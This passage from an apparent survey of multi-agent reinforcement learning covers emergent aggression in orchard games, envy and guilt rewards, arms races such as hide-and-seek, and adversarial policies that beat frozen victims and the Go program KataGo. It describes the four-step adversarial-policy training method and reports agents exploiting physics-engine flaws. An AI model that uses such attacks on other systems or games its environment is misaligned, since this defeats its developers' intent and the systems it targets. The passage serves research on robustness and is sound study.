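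The model leaves out the rival's own beam. To study what happens when both agents can fire, Leibo and colleagues built an empirical payoff matrix, a table of average rewards from playing trained policies against one another. They took peaceful policies from training with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive ones from training with scarce apples and long removals, then paired them in every combination. Most of the games that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed in these games is the temptation to have all the apples to oneself. Fear arises because an agent that never fires at an aggressive rival gets no time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents each get some by taking turns removing each other. The two kinds of policy may also differ in how well they gather apples, so the matrix does not isolate the effect of the beam.

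### Why larger networks fought more but also hunted together more

In Leibo and colleagues' second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and when either touches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward. Each wolf receives a larger reward for a joint capture than for a lone one. Wolves hunted together more often when the researchers increased the radius or the bonus for joint captures. Some wolves met first and then went after the prey, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. The payoff matrices for Wolfpack included Prisoner's Dilemmas, as in Gathering, but also games of Chicken and Stag Hunts.

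Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other agent, but to hit the other agent it has to track a moving target and line up the beam. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, while joint hunting requires each wolf to adjust to the other's position. In both games, the larger network was better at the behaviour that depends on the other agent.

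This explanation fits both results, but the experiment does not test it separately. One test would be to widen the beam in Gathering, so that aiming is easy, and see whether small networks then fight as much as large ones. If the explanation is right, predicting whether more capable agents will be more or less aggressive requires knowing which behaviour takes more skill, as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma payoff matrix.

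Giving agents a larger memory of past play to learn from, and so more experience of the other agent, had a more uniform effect, reducing defection in both games. In Gathering, according to Leibo and colleagues, the extra experience helped agents dodge more than it helped them aim. In Wolfpack, it gave them more chances to learn to hunt together.

### When agents cause the scarcity themselves

In Gathering, the researchers decided how scarce the apples were. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which scarcity depends on how the agents harvest. As in Commons Harvest, apples grow back more slowly as a patch empties. At each step, an empty spot refills with probability 0.1 with more than four apples within two squares, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and 0 with none. One hit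 from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps and, as in Gathering, earns the attacker no reward.

A single agent learned to harvest sustainably, but groups went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, apples remained plentiful, and the agents soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. They then became so good at gathering that they stripped the orchard about halfway through an episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they moved at random. At about episode 1,500, they began to fire at one another, first when hardly any apples were left and later when there were more.

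As the fighting spread, the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, because agents that were out of the game could not pick apples and the orchard had time to regrow. In a control experiment without the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode, so this competitive over-harvesting did not depend on having a weapon. When agents had the beam, their adversarial behaviour reduced the over-harvesting as a side effect.

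Under the removal model, agents in a large group should have little reason to fire. If twelve agents share 1.2 apples per step, removing one for 25 steps gains each of the others only about 0.23 of an apple, because eleven agents divide the benefit. With two agents and the same share each, the remaining agent gained 2.5 apples. Agents in large groups probably still have a reason to fire because apples grow in patches, where an agent often has only one or two rivals for the apples within reach. Perolat and colleagues found that late in training, a policy that used the beam earned more than one that did not, however many other agents used it. The equilibrium was therefore for every agent to fire, though the group earned most in total when seven agents refrained.

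Firing also let agents hold territory. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent kept to a small part of the map, drove the others out and harvested its area sustainably. It collected more apples than the others, which generally exhausted the rest of the map. A single owner has a reason to leave some apples unpicked because it will get the ones that grow back.

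When all twelve agents had the beam, rewards were more unequal on maps divided into walled regions with one entrance each than on maps with several entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded when the regions were equally productive, but when apples grew faster in one region, the other agents never caught up.

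### Hawks and doves

A head start in learning can also determine which agent gives way. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two deep Q-networks to cross a 64-by-64 grid, either head-on or at right angles to each other. The scarce resource was the space where their paths met. Each agent received a reward for reaching the opposite edge, a small penalty for every step and a large penalty for a collision.

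One agent learned to go straight while the other learned to step aside or wait, even though their starting positions were symmetric. The agent that found the reward first became the one that went straight, because it could work on shortening its path while the other was still learning to reach the far edge. An agent gets the most reward by going straight past a rival that gives way, somewhat less by giving way, and far less by colliding. These payoffs make the game a version of Chicken, which biologists call Hawk–Dove, and the two roles are one of its equilibria.

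The "hawk" in this experiment competes but does not act adversarially, because going straight would be its best path even on an empty grid. Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report how many training runs ended with these roles, so the result is better evidence that such roles can emerge than of how often they do.

### Language models in the orchard

Language-model agents start with general knowledge about games and read the rules before they play. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a version of the harvesting game. Five agents shared an orchard and could not communicate, and each had its own score. Agents could zap each other, which sent the target back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps without changing either agent's score. Each group played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and kept notes from one trial to the next.

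Every team exhausted the orchard in every trial. Teams made up of copies of Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive longest, by waiting for apples to regrow, and scored an average of 13.5 points per agent. The other models scored between 8.3 and 10.2. But from the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that leaving apples to regrow was rarely worthwhile. One wrote: "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". When a single Claude agent played with four other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and its score fell to the others' level. With only three maps per model, the exact differences between models are uncertain, but all teams except the all-Claude ones lost the orchard early.

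Guo and colleagues do not report how often agents zapped each other. In one sample record, rivals sent a GPT-6 Sol agent back to its starting point three times within the first 40 steps. In the mixed group, a Claude agent noted that one or two zaps had not stopped the agent stripping the most apples. The removal model helps explain why zapping was of little use to any one agent. If apples are scarce, removing one of five agents gains each of the others only a tenth of what an agent would gain by removing its only rival.

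Language models can also write the program that the agents follow. Gallego (2026, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs for Gathering, with ten agents running the same code. The models revised their programs three times. Some saw only the average reward after each attempt, while others also saw measures of equality, sustainability and peace. They wrote elaborate combat routines when they saw only the reward, but with the extra measures they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never fired.

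Fighting brought no advantage in this experiment. Claude's programs harvested an average of 3.47 apples per step with reward alone and 3.53 with the extra measures, while Gemini's harvested 4.58 and 4.59. The score was averaged over agents running identical code, so a program could not raise it merely by moving apples from one agent to another. Territories also appear in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), where the best Gathering program by Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned each agent its own area and gave the agents almost equal rewards. Agents don't need to defend their areas as long as they all follow the same program, but an agent with a different program could enter them. Gallego leaves groups with differing programs to future work.

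### How much of the aggression was built in

Agents in these games can shoot only because researchers gave them a beam. In Gathering, the beam is one of eight actions and has no use except against a rival. Agents choose it by chance from the start of training, so they only have to learn when attacking increases their reward, not invent an attack. The best evidence that they learn this comes from Perolat and colleagues, whose agents first gave up the beam and returned to it only when apples ran short. The beam was available throughout, so its presence alone cannot explain why agents stopped shooting and then started again.

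Guo and colleagues told their language models in the game's instructions that zapping was one of five things an agent might be working on, and that the target loses time. Gallego's language models could use a ready-made function for aiming the beam. These models' combat routines are therefore weaker evidence of spontaneous aggression than the behaviour of agents that started from random moves.

The rate of fire is only a rough measure of aggression, and Leibo and colleagues call it a proxy. It includes shots that miss and shots fired at random. At the end of training, agents still chose a random action on a tenth of their steps, and about one in eight of those actions fired the beam, which makes about 12 random shots per 1,000 steps. Scarcity could also raise the rate because an agent waiting for the next apple loses little by firing, even with no one to hit. An agent that blocks its rival's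 path without firing, however, counts as peaceful.

Perolat and colleagues measured how much time agents spent out of the game, which leaves out missed shots. Training agents with a beam that removes nobody would test the motive for shooting more directly. If they still fired more when apples were scarce, the gain from removing a rival could not fully explain the shooting in Gathering.

### Rewards that include envy or guilt

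The removal model points to several ways of reducing conflict by changing the environment, such as supplying more apples, shortening removals or making rivals harder to hit. Designers can also change the rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a penalty for inequality:

u_i = r_i − α/(n − 1)·Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(n − 1)·Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

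n is the number of agents, the sums run over all the other agents, and e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards gradually fade. The first penalty, for being behind, is a simple form of envy, and the second, for being ahead, is a simple form of guilt. The values that worked best were α = 5 and β = 0.05. In a group of five, an agent whose running total is one apple below everyone else's loses 5, while an agent one apple above loses 0.05.

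Hughes and colleagues tested envy and guilt in two games with five agents each. The first, Harvest, is similar to Perolat and colleagues' game, but its beam fines the target instead of removing it. A successful fine subtracts 1 from the firing agent's reward and 50 from the target's. The second is a version of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game.

In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. Envy puts a negative weight on the reward of anyone who is ahead, and it led to attacks. For each apple that a richer agent loses, the envious agent's penalty falls by 1.25. Fining the leader reduces the envious agent's own reward by 1, so if the other three agents are well behind, the fine is worthwhile once the leader is more than 0.8 of an apple ahead. The leader has often just over-harvested, so the fine comes at the right time to discourage it. When the researchers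 delayed the envy signal, this policing did not develop.

Envy reduced over-harvesting, but the agents lost a large part of their collective reward to fines. In another test, two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed the other agent's remaining apples, but it gained none by doing so. Selfish agents did not press the button, but envious ones did. The envy penalty that made agents police the orchard also led them to harm another agent when there was nothing to protect.

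Guilt worked better in Clean Up. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning the river, because this lets apples grow for the others. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group did well without losing rewards to fines. But guilt worked only when most or all of the group had it, since selfish agents could exploit the others' cleaning. In Harvest, it brought only a small improvement even when all five agents had it. Guilt gives agents a less reliable signal there, because the later harm to others from picking an apple depends on how many apples are nearby at that moment.

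The versions of the harvesting game also differ in how quickly the orchard recovers. With one apple left nearby, an empty spot refills after an average of 100 steps in Perolat and colleagues' version, 200 in Harvest and 1,000 in *SocialJax*, so a rate of picking that is sustainable in one version may ruin the orchard in another.

The success of a single envious agent in Harvest depended on its seeing every agent's recent rewards and on fines that took away as much reward as 50 apples gave. In Guo and colleagues' orchard, agents never saw each other's scores, and a zapped agent lost only 12 steps and the time it took to walk back. A single Claude agent there could not protect the apples from four others.

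## Arms races between learning agents

In Gathering, agents that learned to fire gave their rivals a reason to learn to dodge. The same thing happens on a larger scale when agents keep training against one another. When one side finds a winning tactic, the other side's reward falls. The losing side's learning algorithm reinforces any change that recovers some of the loss, and eventually that side finds a counter. Then the first side loses reward and has to learn again. Each side's progress sets the next task for the other, which creates a series of tasks that nobody designed, called an autocurriculum.

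An agent may counter its opponent's tactic with a new skill or with an old tactic that happens to beat the current one. In the second case, the agents may cycle through the same tactics without improving. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2019 and used simulated bodies and video games. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models in the same way.

### Wrestling and penalty kicks

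In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained agents in four simulated contests. Each agent controlled either a four-legged "ant" with 8 motorised joints or a humanoid with 17. In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and race to opposite ends of the field. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent tries to get past a blocker. In Sumo, each agent tries to knock the other over or push it out of a ring. In Kick and Defend, one agent takes a penalty kick against the other.

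The winner generally received 1,000 and the loser −1,000, but Run to Goal and Sumo are not strictly zero-sum, because both agents received −1,000 if neither won. The common part of the reward is 0 when one agent wins and −1,000 in a draw. A wrestler therefore gains nothing by holding out for a draw instead of losing, while one that is ahead gains 2,000 by winning instead of drawing. In Run to Goal, stopping the rival doesn't help an agent unless it then reaches its own goal. The ants still learned to block their opponents and topple them with their legs, for the same indirect benefit that led agents in Gathering to fire.

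Agents also learned other tactics and ways to counter them, none of which had its own reward. The blocking humanoid learned to raise its arm, and its opponent eventually learned to duck under it. In one Sumo run, one agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers learned to feint left and right before shooting.

An agent that moves at random almost never wins a contest, so for roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training, Bansal and colleagues rewarded agents for basics such as standing and moving forward, as well as for winning. They then phased out the rewards for basics. Agents that kept receiving them throughout training did worse. In Sumo, these agents learned only to stand and move towards the centre, and they lost to agents that had trained mostly to win.

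The choice of training opponent mattered too. When agents always faced the latest version of their opponent, one of them could get ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in Sumo, then had the resulting agents play one another. These are their average win rates:

| Opponents used in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
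| Versions from the last fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| Versions from the last half | 63% | 36% |
| Versions from the whole history | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent gave the worst results for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best choice of opponent versions differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a decent opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so an agent learns little from beating it.

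Some of the skill carried over to a task without an opponent. Bansal and colleagues exposed a humanoid trained in Sumo to simulated wind, which it had never encountered. It stayed up for an average of 372 steps at the weakest force, against 179 for a humanoid trained alone to walk. At the strongest force, the averages were 123 and 95. Withstanding wind is fairly similar to withstanding a shove, though, so the test provides little evidence about transfer to less similar tasks.

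### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the longest documented race of this kind. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an area with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step, every hider receives a reward of 1 if all hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents receive no reward for touching a box or a ramp. Seekers cannot move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gives hiders time to prepare.

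| Games played in training | Who adapts | New tactic |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both sides | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
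| Later still | Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter |

Baker and colleagues expected the race to end when hiders locked the ramps, but it continued because of a detail in the simulation. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, which works even when they are off the ground. An agent on top of a box can therefore grab the box and move with it, which Baker and colleagues call box surfing. Other agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics engine, and some hiders left the play area, using boxes as shields. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote in a post about the experiment that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment.

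The hiders' last counter-strategy, locking all the boxes, did not restore their reward. Baker and colleagues think that teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. Larger teams divided the work. Two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and three locked 36 per cent more.

In a variant of the game, seekers gained reward by collecting food and hiders lost the same amount. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still unable to move, then walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had neither suggested this adversarial tactic nor directly rewarded it. They had hoped to see a large fort around the food.

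### Teams and leagues

Two other projects from 2019 studied teamwork under competition. In simulated soccer, Baker and colleagues note, agents discovered passing and interception. Passing does not raise the passer's own score, so it makes sense only when teammates share the reward for a goal. DeepMind's agents for Capture the Flag, a video game in which teams steal each other's flags, matched strong human players. They learned in a large population with many possible partners and opponents, and an evolutionary process adjusted how much reward each agent got for events within the game. Baker and colleagues got teamwork in hide-and-seek without a population or evolved rewards.

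AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the game's Grandmaster rank in 2019. DeepMind trained it in a league where the main agents played each other and earlier versions, while other agents, called exploiters, trained to beat the main agents or the league as a whole. An exploiter could rely on a trick that would fail against most other players, because its purpose was to expose a weakness that the main agents would then learn to defend against. An agent that plays only past versions meets only the tactics that earlier training happened to produce, whereas exploiters search for tactics the league cannot yet counter. Policies trained to beat one fixed victim use the same search, but the victim does not learn from its losses.

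### Language models that play against themselves

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three zero-sum text games to find out whether playing them would improve the models' general reasoning. The games were tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation. One model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

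One player position in a game often has an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, and a plain learning rule reinforces the model's reasoning even when a win comes from that advantage. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with such a rule, its reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, which they call thinking collapse. They prevented this by subtracting the average result for each position in each game.

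Liu and colleagues found that self-play improved a model's reasoning more than training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model trained against Gemini went from winning none of their games to winning 62.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues take this combination of more wins and weaker reasoning gains as a sign that it had learned to exploit one opponent. The self-play model won between 50.9 and 52.3 per cent of its games against a version of itself from 16 training steps earlier. These win rates alone do not establish progress, since a learner cycling through rock, paper and scissors also beats its previous version.

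Games against an outside opponent are more informative. Across six games, three of them new to the model, the average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 18.7 to 59.5 per cent. But the untrained model won only 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5 per cent, so part of the rise probably came from learning to play at all. The instruction-tuned version of the model, with no self-play in these games, won 57.6 per cent.

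The same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. A model that had already learned to reason step by step improved far less, from 60.4 to 61.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues looked for habits common to the games and the mathematics. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the mathematics solutions, but calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the games and only 28 per cent of the solutions.

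Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, argue that a reward for winning reinforces game-specific rules of thumb as readily as general reasoning. When they reran SPIRAL, the score on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, fell from 50 per cent to 45, a difference of two problems, while the score on Minerva, another mathematics test, rose from 24.3 to 42.3. Their own method has GPT-4 grade how abstract the model's reasoning is and how well it develops, then uses the grades to adjust the reward. The model then scored 60 per cent on AMC-23 and beat the SPIRAL rerun on eight of nine tests, though its training signal no longer came from competition alone.

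A larger experiment separates copying from competing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had language models write new zero-sum games, ending up with 336 variants in 29 families. A small model first imitated a larger one playing these games against itself, then trained by its own self-play. The scores are averages over 13 reasoning tests:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
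|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Imitation brought most of the gain, and self-play added at most 2.8 points. Much of the gain from imitation did not depend on games either. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.8 after imitating the larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, and Mistral-Nemo did better with those than with games. But self-play came second, after imitation had already produced the easier gains. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods from the same starting point, and self-play scored 44.5 to imitation's 39.7. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses games differently, to produce training data that other models can reuse.

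Some reasoning skill seems to transfer, mostly in models that had little to begin with. All of these models were small, and the tests measured reasoning and game play. It is a separate question whether a model trained to win zero-sum games also becomes more competitive towards a partner whose interests it partly shares, and that question matters more for mixed-motive games.

### Why a race can go in circles

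Bansal and colleagues noticed that win rates oscillated in long training runs as agents adapted to their particular opponents. A small game shows how this can happen. Player 1 chooses a number x, player 2 chooses a number y, and their rewards are

u1 = (1 − m)·xy − m·(x² + y²)/2

u2 = −(1 − m)·xy − m·(x² + y²)/2

where m lies between 0 and 1. The opposed part is (1 − m)·xy: player 1 gains when x and y have the same sign, player 2 when the signs differ. The common part is −m·(x² + y²)/2, so both lose when either number is far from zero. The only equilibrium is at x = y = 0.

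Suppose that both players learn at the same time, each changing its own number in the direction that raises its own reward. The rates of change are

dx/dt = −m·x + (1 − m)·y

dy/dt = −(1 − m)·x − m·y

When m = 0, the game is zero-sum and the players circle the equilibrium. If x and y are both positive, player 2 lowers y until it is negative. Player 1 then lowers x until it is negative too, player 2 raises y until it is positive, and player 1 does the same with x. Each change is a sensible response to the other player's last one, but after these four changes the players are back where they started.

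The matrix of these two equations has the eigenvalues −m ± i·(1 − m). The imaginary part, 1 − m, is the speed of rotation and comes from the opposed part of the rewards. The real part, −m, comes from the common part and makes the players' distance from equilibrium shrink in proportion to e^(−mt). The table shows how much of that distance remains after one full turn. The last column shows the limit on step size when players move in separate steps, as real learning algorithms do.

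| m | Distance left after one turn | Step size must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | no step size works |
| 0.01 | 94% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2 |

In the zero-sum game, learners that take fixed-size steps spiral away from equilibrium, whatever the step size. With a step size of 0.1, they are 64 per cent further from it after 100 steps than when they started. Adding a small shared component to their payoffs makes them spiral towards equilibrium instead, provided the steps are also small.

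*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) explains the circling by a conservation law. The quantity x² + y² stays constant, as energy does in a frictionless pendulum. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) generalises this by splitting the matrix that describes how each player's gradient responds to everyone's choices into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. A game with only the symmetric part is a potential game, in which the players together behave like one learner climbing a single hill. A game with only the antisymmetric part is what Letcher and colleagues call a Hamiltonian game, which has a conserved quantity. In the example, the symmetric part has −m on the diagonal, and the antisymmetric part has 1 − m and −(1 − m) off the diagonal. Letcher and colleagues used the split to design a learning rule that corrects for the rotation and finds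 stable points.

This is a split of the learning dynamics and need not match the split of rewards into common and opposed parts. Reward terms that a player cannot affect make no difference to its choices, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma that is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Reversing the sign of the y² term for player 1 and of the x² term for player 2 gives rewards of (1 − m)·xy − m·x²/2 + m·y²/2 for player 1 and the negative of that for player 2. This game is zero-sum, yet its players spiral inwards along the same path as before. The penalty on each player's own extreme choices damps the rotation. In the original example that penalty is also the common part, but in other games a common interest may not stabilise learning at all.

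Another limit is that a game as a whole cannot in general be written as a potential game plus a Hamiltonian game, as *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out. The matrix can always be split at each point, but the pieces from different points may not fit together into two games. For large neural networks, the calculation can therefore indicate what might go wrong near an equilibrium, but it doesn't predict which races will cycle.

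Besides using old versions as opponents, Bansal and colleagues tried to limit such cycling by training three policies together as a pool, each playing against the others at random. The best policy from the pool clearly beat the best of three separately trained policies with the humanoid body, but did no better than the separately trained ones with the ant body.

### Competition as a spur to exploration

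When there are more than two players and their interests partly align, competition can push agents away from crowded places and towards ones they would not otherwise have tried. Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)*, compare this to competitive exclusion in ecology, where a species that already occupies a niche makes it less attractive to newcomers.

A 2019 experiment used a game called Clamity. Each player is a larval clam that chooses where to settle, then grows a shell and receives a steady reward proportional to the shell's size. Clams that settle close together stay small. Agents trained in a crowd learned to spread out, and so found richer patches far from where they had started. When the researchers tested agents alone, those that had trained with rivals were better at escaping mediocre solutions.

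Suppose, for example, that a nearby patch is worth 4, a distant one 6 and the barren ground between them 1. A lone learner at the nearby patch loses 3 as soon as it moves away, so it stays. If five learners share the patch, each gets only 0.8, so an agent does better by moving to the barren ground, and from there it can find the distant patch. Crowding has the same effect at a good patch, so competition can also drive agents away from the best place they have found.

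An arms race may not require separate agents. Sunehag and colleagues built a single agent with several competing internal policies. When one policy visits a place, the others assign that place a lower value. In their test environments, an ordinary learner settled for an easy strategy with a low reward, while the agent with competing policies found a harder strategy with a higher reward.

### Does competition produce complexity by itself?

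Bansal and colleagues argue that competing agents can develop behaviour far more complex than their environment, and Baker and colleagues suggest that self-play in a sufficiently complex environment could lead to open-ended growth. Baker and colleagues' comparison of hide-and-seek with training that rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations offers some support for this. Competition gave the hide-and-seek agents a reason to build something, while the agents rewarded for novelty moved boxes around without apparent purpose. The latter also moved boxes less when the researchers counted more details of the scene as new.

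But competition alone is not enough to sustain an arms race. Sunehag and colleagues note that self-play can stop at an equilibrium that takes little intelligence, such as choosing at random in rock-paper-scissors. Tic-tac-toe has a similar end point, because two perfect players always draw. In hide-and-seek, the number of stages depended on the map. With random walls, even games of one hider against one seeker went through all six stages. Without walls, games with varying team sizes reached four stages, and one-on-one games reached only two. Agents never learned to lock the ramps when they trained in smaller batches, or when the network that estimates future reward received only the agent's own observations.

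The skills were also narrower than they appear in the videos. Baker and colleagues tested trained hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks, and on three of them these agents did somewhat better than agents without that training. They learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though they had in effect practised this for millions of games. Agents from the first stage of training, before any tool use, did about as well on building tasks as agents from the last stage.

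In the language-model experiments, a wider variety of games also helped. When Li and colleagues raised the number of game families from 4 to 23 while keeping the amount of imitation data fixed, the average test score rose from 59.1 to 63.5. Competition keeps agents searching for new strategies, but the environment limits what they can find. Baker and colleagues think hide-and-seek in its present form probably has no seventh stage. Its last two stages exist only because an agent can push itself along while standing on a box.

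## Exploiting another agent's weaknesses and its learning

In an arms race both sides keep learning, so each eventually counters the other's winning tactics. An agent that has stopped learning can't do this. Developers of safety-critical systems normally test a policy and then freeze it, so a rival can play against the frozen policy until it finds a mistake the policy makes reliably. A rival can also exploit an agent that keeps learning, by rewarding and punishing it until it learns to do what suits the rival.

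### Training against a frozen victim

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed how to attack a fixed agent, which they call the victim, using ordinary reinforcement learning. An adversarial policy is one trained to beat a particular victim by finding its errors. The training has four steps:

1. Freeze the victim's policy, so that it always responds to the same observations with the same action probabilities.
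2. Treat the victim as part of the environment. The next state then depends only on the attacker's action and chance, and the two-player game becomes a single-agent problem.
3. Give the attacker a positive reward at the end of a game it wins and a negative one if it loses or draws.
4. Train it with a standard algorithm. Gleave and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes successful actions more likely but limits how far the policy moves in each update.

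The attacker sees what the victim does but has no access to its network. Because the victim is frozen, the attacker's environment doesn't change while it trains, which removes the main difficulty of independent learning. With perfect training the attacker would learn a best response to the victim, but in practice it learns an approximation.

The victims were the humanoids and ants that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as long. In You Shall Not Pass, where a blocker has to stop a runner, the normal blocker won 47 per cent of games and the adversarial one won 86 per cent. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

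Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner fell because of what it observed. They replaced its reading of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. This "masked" runner won 99 per cent of games against the adversarial blocker, although it lost 78 per cent against the normal one. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games against the unmasked runner, which shows that the attacker had found particular postures that disrupted the runner's network, rather than winning through strangeness alone.

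Sumo gave the attacker less freedom, since a wrestler that falls loses at once. The adversarial wrestler learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games, but the attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of games against two others, less often than normal opponents did. The attack worked much worse when both wrestlers had ant bodies instead of humanoid ones. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker can manipulate fewer numbers in the victim's observations with an ant's joints (15) than with a humanoid's (24), but the two bodies also differ in other ways.

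Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to around 10 per cent. A runner that trained only against the attacker lost its skill against the normal blocker, while one that trained against both kept most of it. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the first had. The new attackers lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so retraining had at least forced them to make contact.

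### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated wrestlers were clumsy, and a more capable victim might not have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move, and it is superhuman at about 64 visits.

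The attackers also searched ahead, but they predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. They trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as they won, because a beginner learns little from losing every game. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

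With a hand-written rule against early passing, KataGo beat this attacker in all of 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and the new attacker exploited a deeper fault. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

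This "cyclic" attack won 97 per cent of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on good consumer hardware, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker is not a strong player in general, and human amateurs beat it.

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. The strategy transferred far better than the trained network did. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human can adapt the strategy to each program, whereas the trained attacker still chooses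 its moves based on how KataGo would reply.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from cyclic positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which attacker and victim took turns to train. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the design of the network was at fault. They trained new attackers against each:

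| Defence | New attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | "Gift": KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
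| Same victim | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same victim | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

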